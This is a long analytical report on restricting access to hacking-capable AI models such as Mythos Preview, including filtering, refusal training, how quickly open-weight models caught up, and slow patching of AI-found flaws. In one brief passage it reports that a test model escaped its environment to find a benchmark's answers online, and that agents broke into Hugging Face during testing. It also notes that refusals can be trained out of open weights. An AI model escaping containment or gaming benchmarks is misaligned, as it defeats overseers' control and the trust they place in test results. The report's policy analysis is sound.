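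Filtering the training data removes specific knowledge and practice, which can leave a model less able to hack, and the effect remains in the weights after someone downloads them. Filtering cannot remove the skill a model derives from general programming and reasoning, which seems to have been most of the skill in Moonshot's test. It also weakens the model for everyone, including a hospital checking its own software, so a developer that wants to serve defenders needs a second, unfiltered model. With open weights, a skilled user could restore some of the lost ability through the kind of practice that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3, but this takes expertise and a great deal of hardware, which would stop most amateurs.

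Changing the trained model usually means teaching it to refuse. A developer can then keep one set of general abilities and adjust only how readily the model uses them, as OpenAI does. But the hacking ability stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Refusal training also has to be thorough to work. K3's safeguards did not block the government testers' requests to build exploits and attack a simulated network. Developers could also try to delete hacking knowledge from a finished model, a method called unlearning, but none of the companies has reported using it on these models.

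Unlike changes to the training data or weights, safeguards at the point of use can take account of who is asking and what they want to do. For example, The Hacker News reports that Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities but redirects requests to its Opus models if they involve scanning a program without its source code. This rule makes some sense as a rough test of purpose, since a company usually has the source code of its own software and an outsider often does not. It fails for open-source software, whose code everyone can read. Such safeguards do not remove the skill from the model. They work only while the developer hosts the model, and only as well as their filters and identity checks.

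For now, a developer can lower a model's hacking skill somewhat during training but must rely on refusals and access rules for most of the protection. Filtering the training data is most useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't intervene after releasing them. For hosted models, filtering would remove skills that vetted defenders need and reduce risk only by a fairly small amount.

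### What "narrow" describes

Mythos, Astra and K3.1 Pro are general systems rather than narrow ones, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber shares its core with a model that writes games and analyzes financial data.

"Narrow" describes the task better than it describes the AI, provided the task is as specific as building exploits for browser engines. Hacking as a whole is too varied to be called narrow. For example, the 2025 agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested was about 800 times as fast as human experts on the easiest puzzles but slower than them on the hardest.

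"Narrow" also describes the access that developers grant. An approved customer of GPT-5.5-Cyber got a general model with permission to do a limited range of dangerous work. A rule for narrow hacking tools could therefore miss general models that have the same skill. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to Baptista. Officials would have to decide whether a general model that can do both counts as such a tool. The rule would cover most leading models if it does, but would miss the most capable ones if it doesn't.

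A better version of Moonshot's comparison could settle how far the skill is separable. A developer would train two models from scratch with the same computing power, one on all its data and the other with security material replaced at every stage by other demanding code, so that the filtered model got as much practice. Independent testers would then measure both models, with refusals off, on ordinary programming, long agent tasks, and finding, fixing and exploiting flaws. They would need hundreds of flaws that became public after training ended. If the filtered model matched the other on everything except exploitation, the skill would be separable.

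The developer should repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a filter that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones that can work out more for themselves. Testers should also give the filtered models small amounts of security training and record how quickly the skill returns. If it returns within a few days, filtering would still protect a hosted model but would give little protection once the weights were public. Using only small models would make the experiment cheaper, but the results would be uninformative if those models were too weak to build exploits even with the security material.

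## How long does a lead over attackers last?

Restricting a model helps defenders only until attackers get the same ability elsewhere. The length of the lead varies by skill, because rivals matched Mythos Preview on some skills sooner than on others. It also depends on how rivals release their models. A rival that restricts access ends Anthropic's monopoly without giving attackers anything, but one that publishes open weights gives the ability to everyone with enough hardware.

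### Who matched Mythos Preview, and when

| Date (2026) | Model and availability | Result | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, restricted | First to complete The Last Ones | Whole attacks |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5, public with safeguards | Close to an early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | Whole attacks |
| June 9 | Fable 5, public with safeguards | Same model as Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview | Exploit-building, whole attacks |
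| July | Kimi K3, open weights | Completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts | Whole attacks |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, restricted | Slightly above Mythos 5 on CyberGym | Triggering known flaws |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, public with safeguards | 100% on ExploitBench | Exploit-building |
| November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three new ranges | Whole attacks |

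GPT-5.5 was the first model that appeared to match Mythos Preview, after 23 days. AISI reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

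That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had a stronger version from the start, which Epoch AI considers much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. So in April, OpenAI had nearly matched the version that AISI first tested, but probably not the one defenders were using.

Anthropic itself ended part of the exclusivity when it released Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5, completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of end-to-end attacks, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable, completed 16.6%. From June, except during the 18-day suspension, the public could use a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, but its safeguards blocked exploit work.

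Google's September result is weaker evidence of parity. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of an old flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program, which falls short of a working exploit. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the benchmark's practical maximum, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to act on. A narrow lead on CyberGym cannot show that Google's model equals Mythos 5 on harder tasks.

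OpenAI's result a day later is more convincing. GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had gained full control on about half of the flaws. Even if Astra's training data included some of the answers, OpenAI had very probably passed Mythos Preview at exploit-building within five months. A rival may have caught up earlier. In the July comparison by UK AISI and CAISI, the leading models did about as well as Mythos Preview on average, though that average may include Anthropic's own models.

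Attackers gain most when a comparable model has open weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. By then, four public closed models had also completed it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. But K3 built no full exploit on ExploitBench, and Irregular recorded no verified successes for it on FrontierCyber, a harder set of vulnerability research tasks. An attacker with K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but still lacked many of the capabilities that made Mythos Preview unusual.

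K3.1 Pro came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, covers three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, and its weights came out five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

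The evidence on how well K3.1 Pro builds exploits is weaker because it comes from Moonshot's own test. Constantin reports that Moonshot considers the model still behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up with Mythos at carrying out whole attacks but not yet at building exploits.

None of these tests separately measures the ability to find unknown flaws in source code. Attackers may never have been far behind in that skill, because earlier models were already good at it. In April, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that smaller models might achieve results comparable to Mythos's with more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, thought it significant that Mythos found and confirmed flaws in large codebases without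 help. If both are right, the lead in finding flaws was short over experts from the start and longer over amateurs.

### What the developers expected

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar cyber abilities in 6 to 18 months (October 2026 to October 2027). In June it forecast that many companies would have such models by some point between December 2026 and June 2027.

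The April forecast was too long for OpenAI, which probably passed Mythos Preview at exploit-building by early September. It was about right for open weights, since K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, near the early end of the range. The June forecast is harder to judge because "many" is vague. OpenAI and Moonshot had both reached roughly the level it described on at least one important skill before December, and Google may have done so too. Moonshot published its weights a month before the forecast period began.

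If either forecast was wrong, it overestimated how much time defenders had. A defender who planned around the middle of the April range would have expected to keep the lead over users of open weights until April 2027, but would have lost it about five months earlier, at least for attacks on networks.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, gives the best estimate of the lag in cyber ability specifically. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the leading closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. The table shows the results for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

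| Open-weight model | Closed match on short tasks | Lag | Closed match on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put open models' lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but understates V4-Pro's lag on whole attacks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might lag the frontier by slightly less.

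In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open model K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched the best closed models of June, a gap of four and a half months. In December, AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

A steady lag does not keep attackers at a steady level. On AISI's trend from before Mythos, with task length doubling every 4.7 months, a model that trails by L months can handle tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of:

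2^(L/4.7)

With a lag of four months, the leader's limit is 1.8 times the open model's, and with a lag of seven months it is 2.8 times. The open model's limit doubles as often as the leader's, so a defender who could withstand last spring's open models may be unable to withstand this autumn's, even though the gap between open and closed models has not changed.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) drew a stronger conclusion in June. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these abilities from malicious users. The claim was premature for the abilities that set Mythos apart, because GLM-5.2, then the best open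 model for cyber work, reached only step 11 of 32 on average in The Last Ones. By November the claim was largely true of attacks on networks like AISI's, but Uren did not account for the months of protection that defenders might have gained in between.

### What shortens the lead

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without repeating all the work behind it. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese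 models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The timing weakens the accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Fable had been online for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out on July 16. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it hardly had time to build most of K3's ability from them. This objection does not apply to distillation from older models, or from Fable for K3.1 Pro.

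If distillation matters a great deal, restricted release also lengthens the lead by leaving rivals with fewer of the model's answers to train on. A public version with safeguards gives up part of this benefit, because rivals can still copy its general coding skill.

Falling costs also help attackers. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker can make up for a less reliable model by spending the savings on more attempts. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At the $46 per attempt that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, these would cost about $1,000. However, repeated attempts work only if nobody notices the failures,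 and they cannot help with a task the model never solves.

A developer can also narrow the gap by training an existing model further. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, only about three months after the original. Defenders who watch only for entirely new models may miss such an improvement.

### What may lengthen it

A US rule that took effect on November 19 could slow Chinese developers. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting time on such chips abroad because export rules stopped them from importing the chips. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*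 (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the lead even if each new model were still only five months behind on its first day, because the gap grows until the next release. With a release every six months, users of the company's models would be about eight months behind the closed frontier on average (5 + 6/2). With one a year, they would be about eleven months behind (5 + 12/2). The real effect would probably be smaller, because attackers could switch to another company's open model.

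The rule also came too late to affect models already released. Anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro can keep using it on hardware outside China, and can train it further. Enforcement is uncertain too. Constantin reports that the White House had already accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The rule may delay the next open model that matches a restricted one, but it does not remove the ability attackers gained in November.

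### What followed wider availability

The release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous Mythos was. Some skeptics argued in the spring that Mythos could not be very dangerous, because GPT-5.5 was about as capable. The two models were less alike than this argument assumes, and the public could use GPT-5.5 only with safeguards. The evidence would have been weak even if the models had been more alike and GPT-5.5 had been released without safeguards.

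Suppose that catastrophic attacks occur at random at a rate of r₀ a year without the release and r₁ a year with it. If nothing happens for T years, the odds that the release raised the rate to r₁ should change by a factor of:

e^(−(r₁ − r₀)T)

About six weeks passed between AISI's report on GPT-5.5 and Epoch's discussion of the argument. Six weeks without a catastrophic attack would lower the odds that the release had doubled the rate of such attacks, from one every two years to one a year, by only about 6%. Reducing those odds tenfold would take about 4.6 years without an attack. The same six weeks would cut the odds of a rise to ten attacks a year to about a third of their earlier value. Early calm is therefore evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it barely counts against a moderate increase in risk that would still be very harmful.

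The lack of reported attacks is even less informative because intruders may spend months preparing, and victims may not notice a theft or may keep it secret. Defenders were also patching during the same period, so it may be that the release was harmless or that repairs offset the danger.

A large attack after a release is poor evidence too, as the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea. In *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), Eric Schiffer, whom Fox Business describes as a cybersecurity expert, said the theft signaled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". He said this four days before the press reported Binance's own account.

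According to Binance, the attackers used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the danger came from AI that Binance had installed, which is a different problem from attackers getting a powerful model.

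The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic followed the stolen money through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions. It found no evidence that AI agents had decided how to move the money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), which puts the theft at $6.43 billion. This is little evidence of how the thieves broke in. They may have used AI for work that leaves no trace, such as writing messages or preparing for the interviews.

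The published evidence therefore favors Segal over Schiffer, though much of it comes from Binance, which has an interest in how people see its defenses. The thieves could not have downloaded K3.1 Pro's weights, because Moonshot published them on November 4, after the theft. The public account also doesn't mention an exploit built by a model like Mythos. The theft was a costly attack on a company that uses AI, but it provides almost no evidence about how long restricted release protects anyone.

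The clearest cases of models breaking out on their own come from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Constantin reports that K3 later escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. These incidents confirm that models can get past real barriers without detailed human direction, but they don't show how often criminals use such models.

Counts of vulnerabilities have a similar limitation. The steep rise that Epoch AI found in April and May consists of flaws that organizations published, mostly after finding them in their own products, so it reflects defenders' work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, which is a closer measure of attackers' activity. But an entry does not show whether an attacker had help from AI, and entries can also increase because investigators have become better at detecting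 attacks.

### Measuring the lead

To measure the lead directly, an independent tester would have to test a restricted model on the day its first partners get access, then test every important open-weight model on the day its weights come out. The lead in a given skill would end when an open-weight model first matched the restricted model's score. The tester would need separate scores for finding flaws, building exploits and attacking whole networks, using new targets that none of the models could have seen in training.

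The tester should run each model with its safeguards off and an equally good harness. The comparison should be made at equal cost as well as with equal numbers of tokens, because an attacker with a cheaper model can try more often. Ten attempts per model are too few. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate, as in AISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with the newer Mythos Preview, requires about 40 attempts per model. At the $85 that AISI paid for a full run with Opus 4.6, 40 attempts would cost $3,400 for each model on each range.

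These tests would show when attackers could have had the ability. To find out when attackers used it, investigators would need to examine a random sample of real intrusions each month, record signs of AI use by a fixed standard, and note whether the attacker exploited a flaw before or after a patch was available. They would need to start before the next powerful model comes out so that they could compare intrusions before and after its release.

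## Are the flaws fixed while access is restricted?

By November 2026, attackers could download a model that matched Mythos 5 at taking over simulated networks. The more flaws defenders had removed by then, the more they gained from the months before. A flaw stays open to attack until users install a patch, and in open-source software Anthropic has counted far fewer flaws repaired than discovered. Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws faster.

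### From candidate to patch in open-source software

By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans produced 23,019 crashes and suspected flaws that nobody had checked yet. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked some of those the model had rated high or critical in severity.

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
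| Candidates of all severities | 23,019 | – |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% of candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% of those rated high or critical |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Not a subset of the 1,094 |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

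Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but it often overrated their severity. Of the 1,587 real flaws, 493 (31%) turned out to be of medium or low severity. Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the candidates they checked as serious flaws. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is too high if the reviewers began with the most promising candidates.

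The 530 reported flaws are not all among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because about 175 went to maintainers who had asked Anthropic to send findings without waiting for a check. Those 175 had only the model's own severity rating. Some of the other 355 may also fall outside the 1,094, since a reviewer can upgrade a flaw that the model rated medium. Dividing the 75 patches by the 1,094 confirmed flaws would therefore give a meaningless percentage. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

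Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had offered three explanations: many reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The age of the reports explains much of the May figure. Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but this average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

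### The count in November

The age of the reports became a weaker explanation as the months passed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's public totals for May, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* adds the number of confirmed flaws. Anthropic (2026) gives the corresponding totals for November 2. These totals cover flaws of every severity, unlike most of the figures above.

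| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period and received about 650 new reports a month. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that a maintainer would reasonably leave unfixed, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes.

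Most of the 5,087 reports had not passed an independent check. Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, and the other 1,862 came through the outside firms. Those firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, so thousands of confirmed findings had not gone out in a reviewed report. Some of these were duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two days after this count. An attacker who downloaded the model would have had to find the flaws without Anthropic's list. But as far as Anthropic knew, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched on that date.

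### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns the code, checks the findings, writes the patches and ships them, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. A software library maintained by volunteers can depend on a different group of people for each step.

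Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Cloudflare runs much of this software on its own servers, so its customers do not have to install the fixes. However, the 2,000 figure counts only bugs found and does not show how many Cloudflare had repaired.

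Published vulnerabilities provide some indirect evidence of repairs, because a software maker usually publishes a flaw once it has a fix. Epoch AI found that published vulnerabilities rose sharply at 21 major organizations in April and May, which suggests that these organizations were also repairing more flaws. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further because public records appear some time after discovery.

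Companies also fixed flaws quickly with an unrestricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic says these repairs were faster than those in open-source software largely because a company can change its own code without coordinating disclosure with a volunteer. The two sets of flaws may also differ in severity and difficulty.

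Anthropic's October announcement gives the largest total, the 129,000 or more vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners had verified by July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October, and that more than 33,000 of all these flaws had been rated high or critical by then.

Anthropic based the partner figures on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiple is hard to assess, because the partners that found the most may also have been the most willing to answer. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. The open-source dashboard partly fulfills that promise, but the partner figures do not, because they count verified flaws rather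 than repairs.

### An outside check of Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its open-source findings. Each entry begins as a cryptographic hash, and Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the company's other claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of other people's data.

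Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings at the time, and 2,736 of them were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, across 113 projects, while the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. Garrity could not reconcile these two numbers, or the differing totals in Anthropic's separate lists of public advisories.

The gap was wider in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". But over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, to 629. VulnCheck itself attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Vulnerabilities are usually published along with a fix, so the ledger probably lags behind the repairs, and VulnCheck's evidence that repairs have stalled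 is weak.

VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%. This figure shows how little of the model's raw output has led to a known repair. The dashboard's figure, 12.4% of reported flaws, is a fairer measure of how maintainers are doing, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates and nobody can patch a suspected flaw before someone has confirmed it.

Poireault asked Anthropic for comment on the November analysis but had received no reply when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) was published. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore misreads the ledger when it treats about 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic waited. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers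 had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery.

The definitions support VulnCheck on another point, because Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% for reviewed findings includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the model correctly identifies a problem in the code, even if a maintainer may see no reason to act on it. For example, cURL's maintainers decided that most of the flaws they had assessed from Anthropic's November reports were not vulnerabilities.

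Garrity's audit compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers must have downgraded at least 40% of these flaws to medium or low. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most dangerous, so 91.5% is not Claude's usual rate, but the outside firms also lowered many ratings in May. If nearly every report is marked as serious, the ratings do little to help a maintainer decide what to fix first.

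VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. It argues that the danger was overstated, but successful coordinated disclosure would also produce a low rate of exploitation. To distinguish between the two explanations, VulnCheck would need to compare these flaws with others of similar severity that people found without AI.

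### Why repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic's reviewers cannot keep up with its models. Before sending a report, a security firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes an explanation for the maintainer. The published totals imply that reviewers examined about 4,500 candidates between May and November, while the models produced about 15,000 more. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says human capacity to validate findings remains the bottleneck.

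In response, the company lets maintainers skip this queue by joining its scanning service, which sends them reports that no person has reviewed. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need help. The service also moves the work of checking reports from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers who may be volunteers, as Garrity complained.

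Maintainers were overloaded before Mythos existed. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described a stream of low-quality AI reports in March, which led one project to stop paying rewards for reported flaws. Popular projects received most of these reports, and smaller ones feared they would be next. Anthropic says AI reports have since become much better. Better reports can still add to a maintainer's workload, because repairing a real flaw takes longer than dismissing a worthless report. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and by November maintainers had not responded to 29% of its reports.

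Some of the maintainers' work was avoidable. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. The November dashboard lists only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, and some because it had withdrawn them. If the two figures cover the same reports, maintainers received well over a thousand that they did not need.

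Writing the patch also takes time. A maintainer has to find the cause of the flaw and correct it without breaking other programs that rely on the code. They then have to test the change and often make the same change in older versions that people still use. A hurried patch can introduce another flaw or stop the software from working, so taking a few extra days may be the right choice.

The last step is hardest when one piece of software sits inside many products. wolfSSL is a cryptography library in billions of devices, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. A patch exists, but each manufacturer that uses the library has to build the patch into its own product and distribute an update, which the owner then has to install. Some devices will keep the flaw because their manufacturer no longer supports them or no longer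 exists, or because they cannot receive updates.

Organizations that install patches face a growing workload too. A recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time. A hospital or factory may need to test an update before installing it, because a failed update could stop equipment that people depend on. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If the flaws Mythos found take as long, patching them would take almost half of the seven months between the start of Glasswing and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

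### What could speed up repairs

A maintainer can review a good patch faster than they can write one, so it helps if the AI that finds a flaw also suggests a repair. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic reports that they also use it to check new code before release. Checking before release saves more work, because a flaw caught then needs no disclosure and no public patch for users to install.

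A suggested patch still needs testing. The maintainer can confirm that the original demonstration of the flaw no longer works and that the program passes its usual tests, but a patch can pass both checks by blocking one harmful input without fixing the underlying mistake. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can create new risks, as one suggested for cURL would have. AI can reduce the time each repair takes, but someone who knows the software should still approve the change.

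Money can pay for that person's time. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to help maintainers sort and fix incoming reports. If the grants were divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone has reported flaws, each would get about $18,000, far less than a year's pay for an experienced engineer. The grants will do more good if they go to a few projects that many people use but few maintain.

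Machine-checked proofs could remove some of the need for repeated searches. A programmer or an AI model writes a precise statement of what the software must never do, such as write outside the memory set aside for it. The prover then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets this requirement for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof and rejects faulty ones, so the maintainer does not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

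Such proofs used to require too much work for most software, since experts could spend years on one system, but AI models can now do much of this work. The maintainer still has to check that the statement being proved describes the right property. A proof that a program never corrupts memory would not rule out a flaw that lets users log in without a password. The proof may also depend on assumptions about the hardware or other software, and someone has to update it when the code changes. If a proof attempt uncovers a flaw in software already in use, users still have to install the patch.

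When a patch won't arrive soon, defenders can limit the damage in other ways. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help staff notice intruders. Organizations can also keep old devices off the internet. These measures protect against undiscovered flaws as well as those awaiting a patch, but small organizations may lack the staff to set them up.

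### Who gained from the head start

The benefit was clearest for organizations that had access to the model, owned their code and could update it themselves. Mozilla's users benefited without having access to Mythos or knowing that it existed. This supports the argument for giving early access to organizations whose software many people use. Users of open-source projects also benefited if they installed the patches those projects released. Owners of old or unsupported devices benefited much less.

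If Anthropic had given everyone access in April, the same open-source maintainers would have received more reports, so the slow pace of their repairs does not show that it should have done so. Wider access would have been more useful to companies that could find and fix flaws in their own code, but early results with Opus 4.7 suggest that a less capable public model already helped them considerably. A program that aims to protect open-source users should therefore measure its success by the flaws repaired and send maintainers only as many reports as they can handle.

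Some users may even be worse off for a while, because a public patch helps attackers identify the flaw. Suppose that attackers have a chance q of finding a certain flaw by themselves within a year, and that a patch would always reveal it to them. Without a patch, the expected share of machines exposed is q. If a share i of owners install the patch before attackers can use it, the share exposed is 1 − i. Publishing the patch reduces total exposure only if:

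i > 1 − q

If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, more than 90% of owners must install the patch in time. If the chance is 60%, more than 40% must do so. This calculation covers only one year and leaves out the eventual benefit to owners who install the patch late, but it shows that the value of a patch depends heavily on how quickly people install it. As attackers get better models, their chance of finding a flaw rises, and leaving it unpatched becomes more dangerous.

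There is no figure for the share of affected machines that run the patched version. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee the fix is widely installed. For the most serious flaws, software makers could publish the share of machines updated after 7, 30 and 90 days. A browser maker can estimate this from update requests, and researchers can scan the internet for some kinds of outdated server. For many household and industrial devices, manufacturers would have to supply the figures. Without these figures, nobody can tell how many of the 629 patches met Commey's condition by protecting people before attackers had a comparable model.

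## Do restrictions on access hold?

Maintainers have not yet patched most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so a restriction has to keep working for many months. It can fail in four ways:

- An approved user misuses the model.
- An outsider gains access to it.
- Someone gets past the safeguards on the public version.
- The model itself causes harm while its developer is training, testing or using it.

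The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some developers' safety policies distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional harm. Vetting users addresses only deliberate misuse.

### Misuse by approved users

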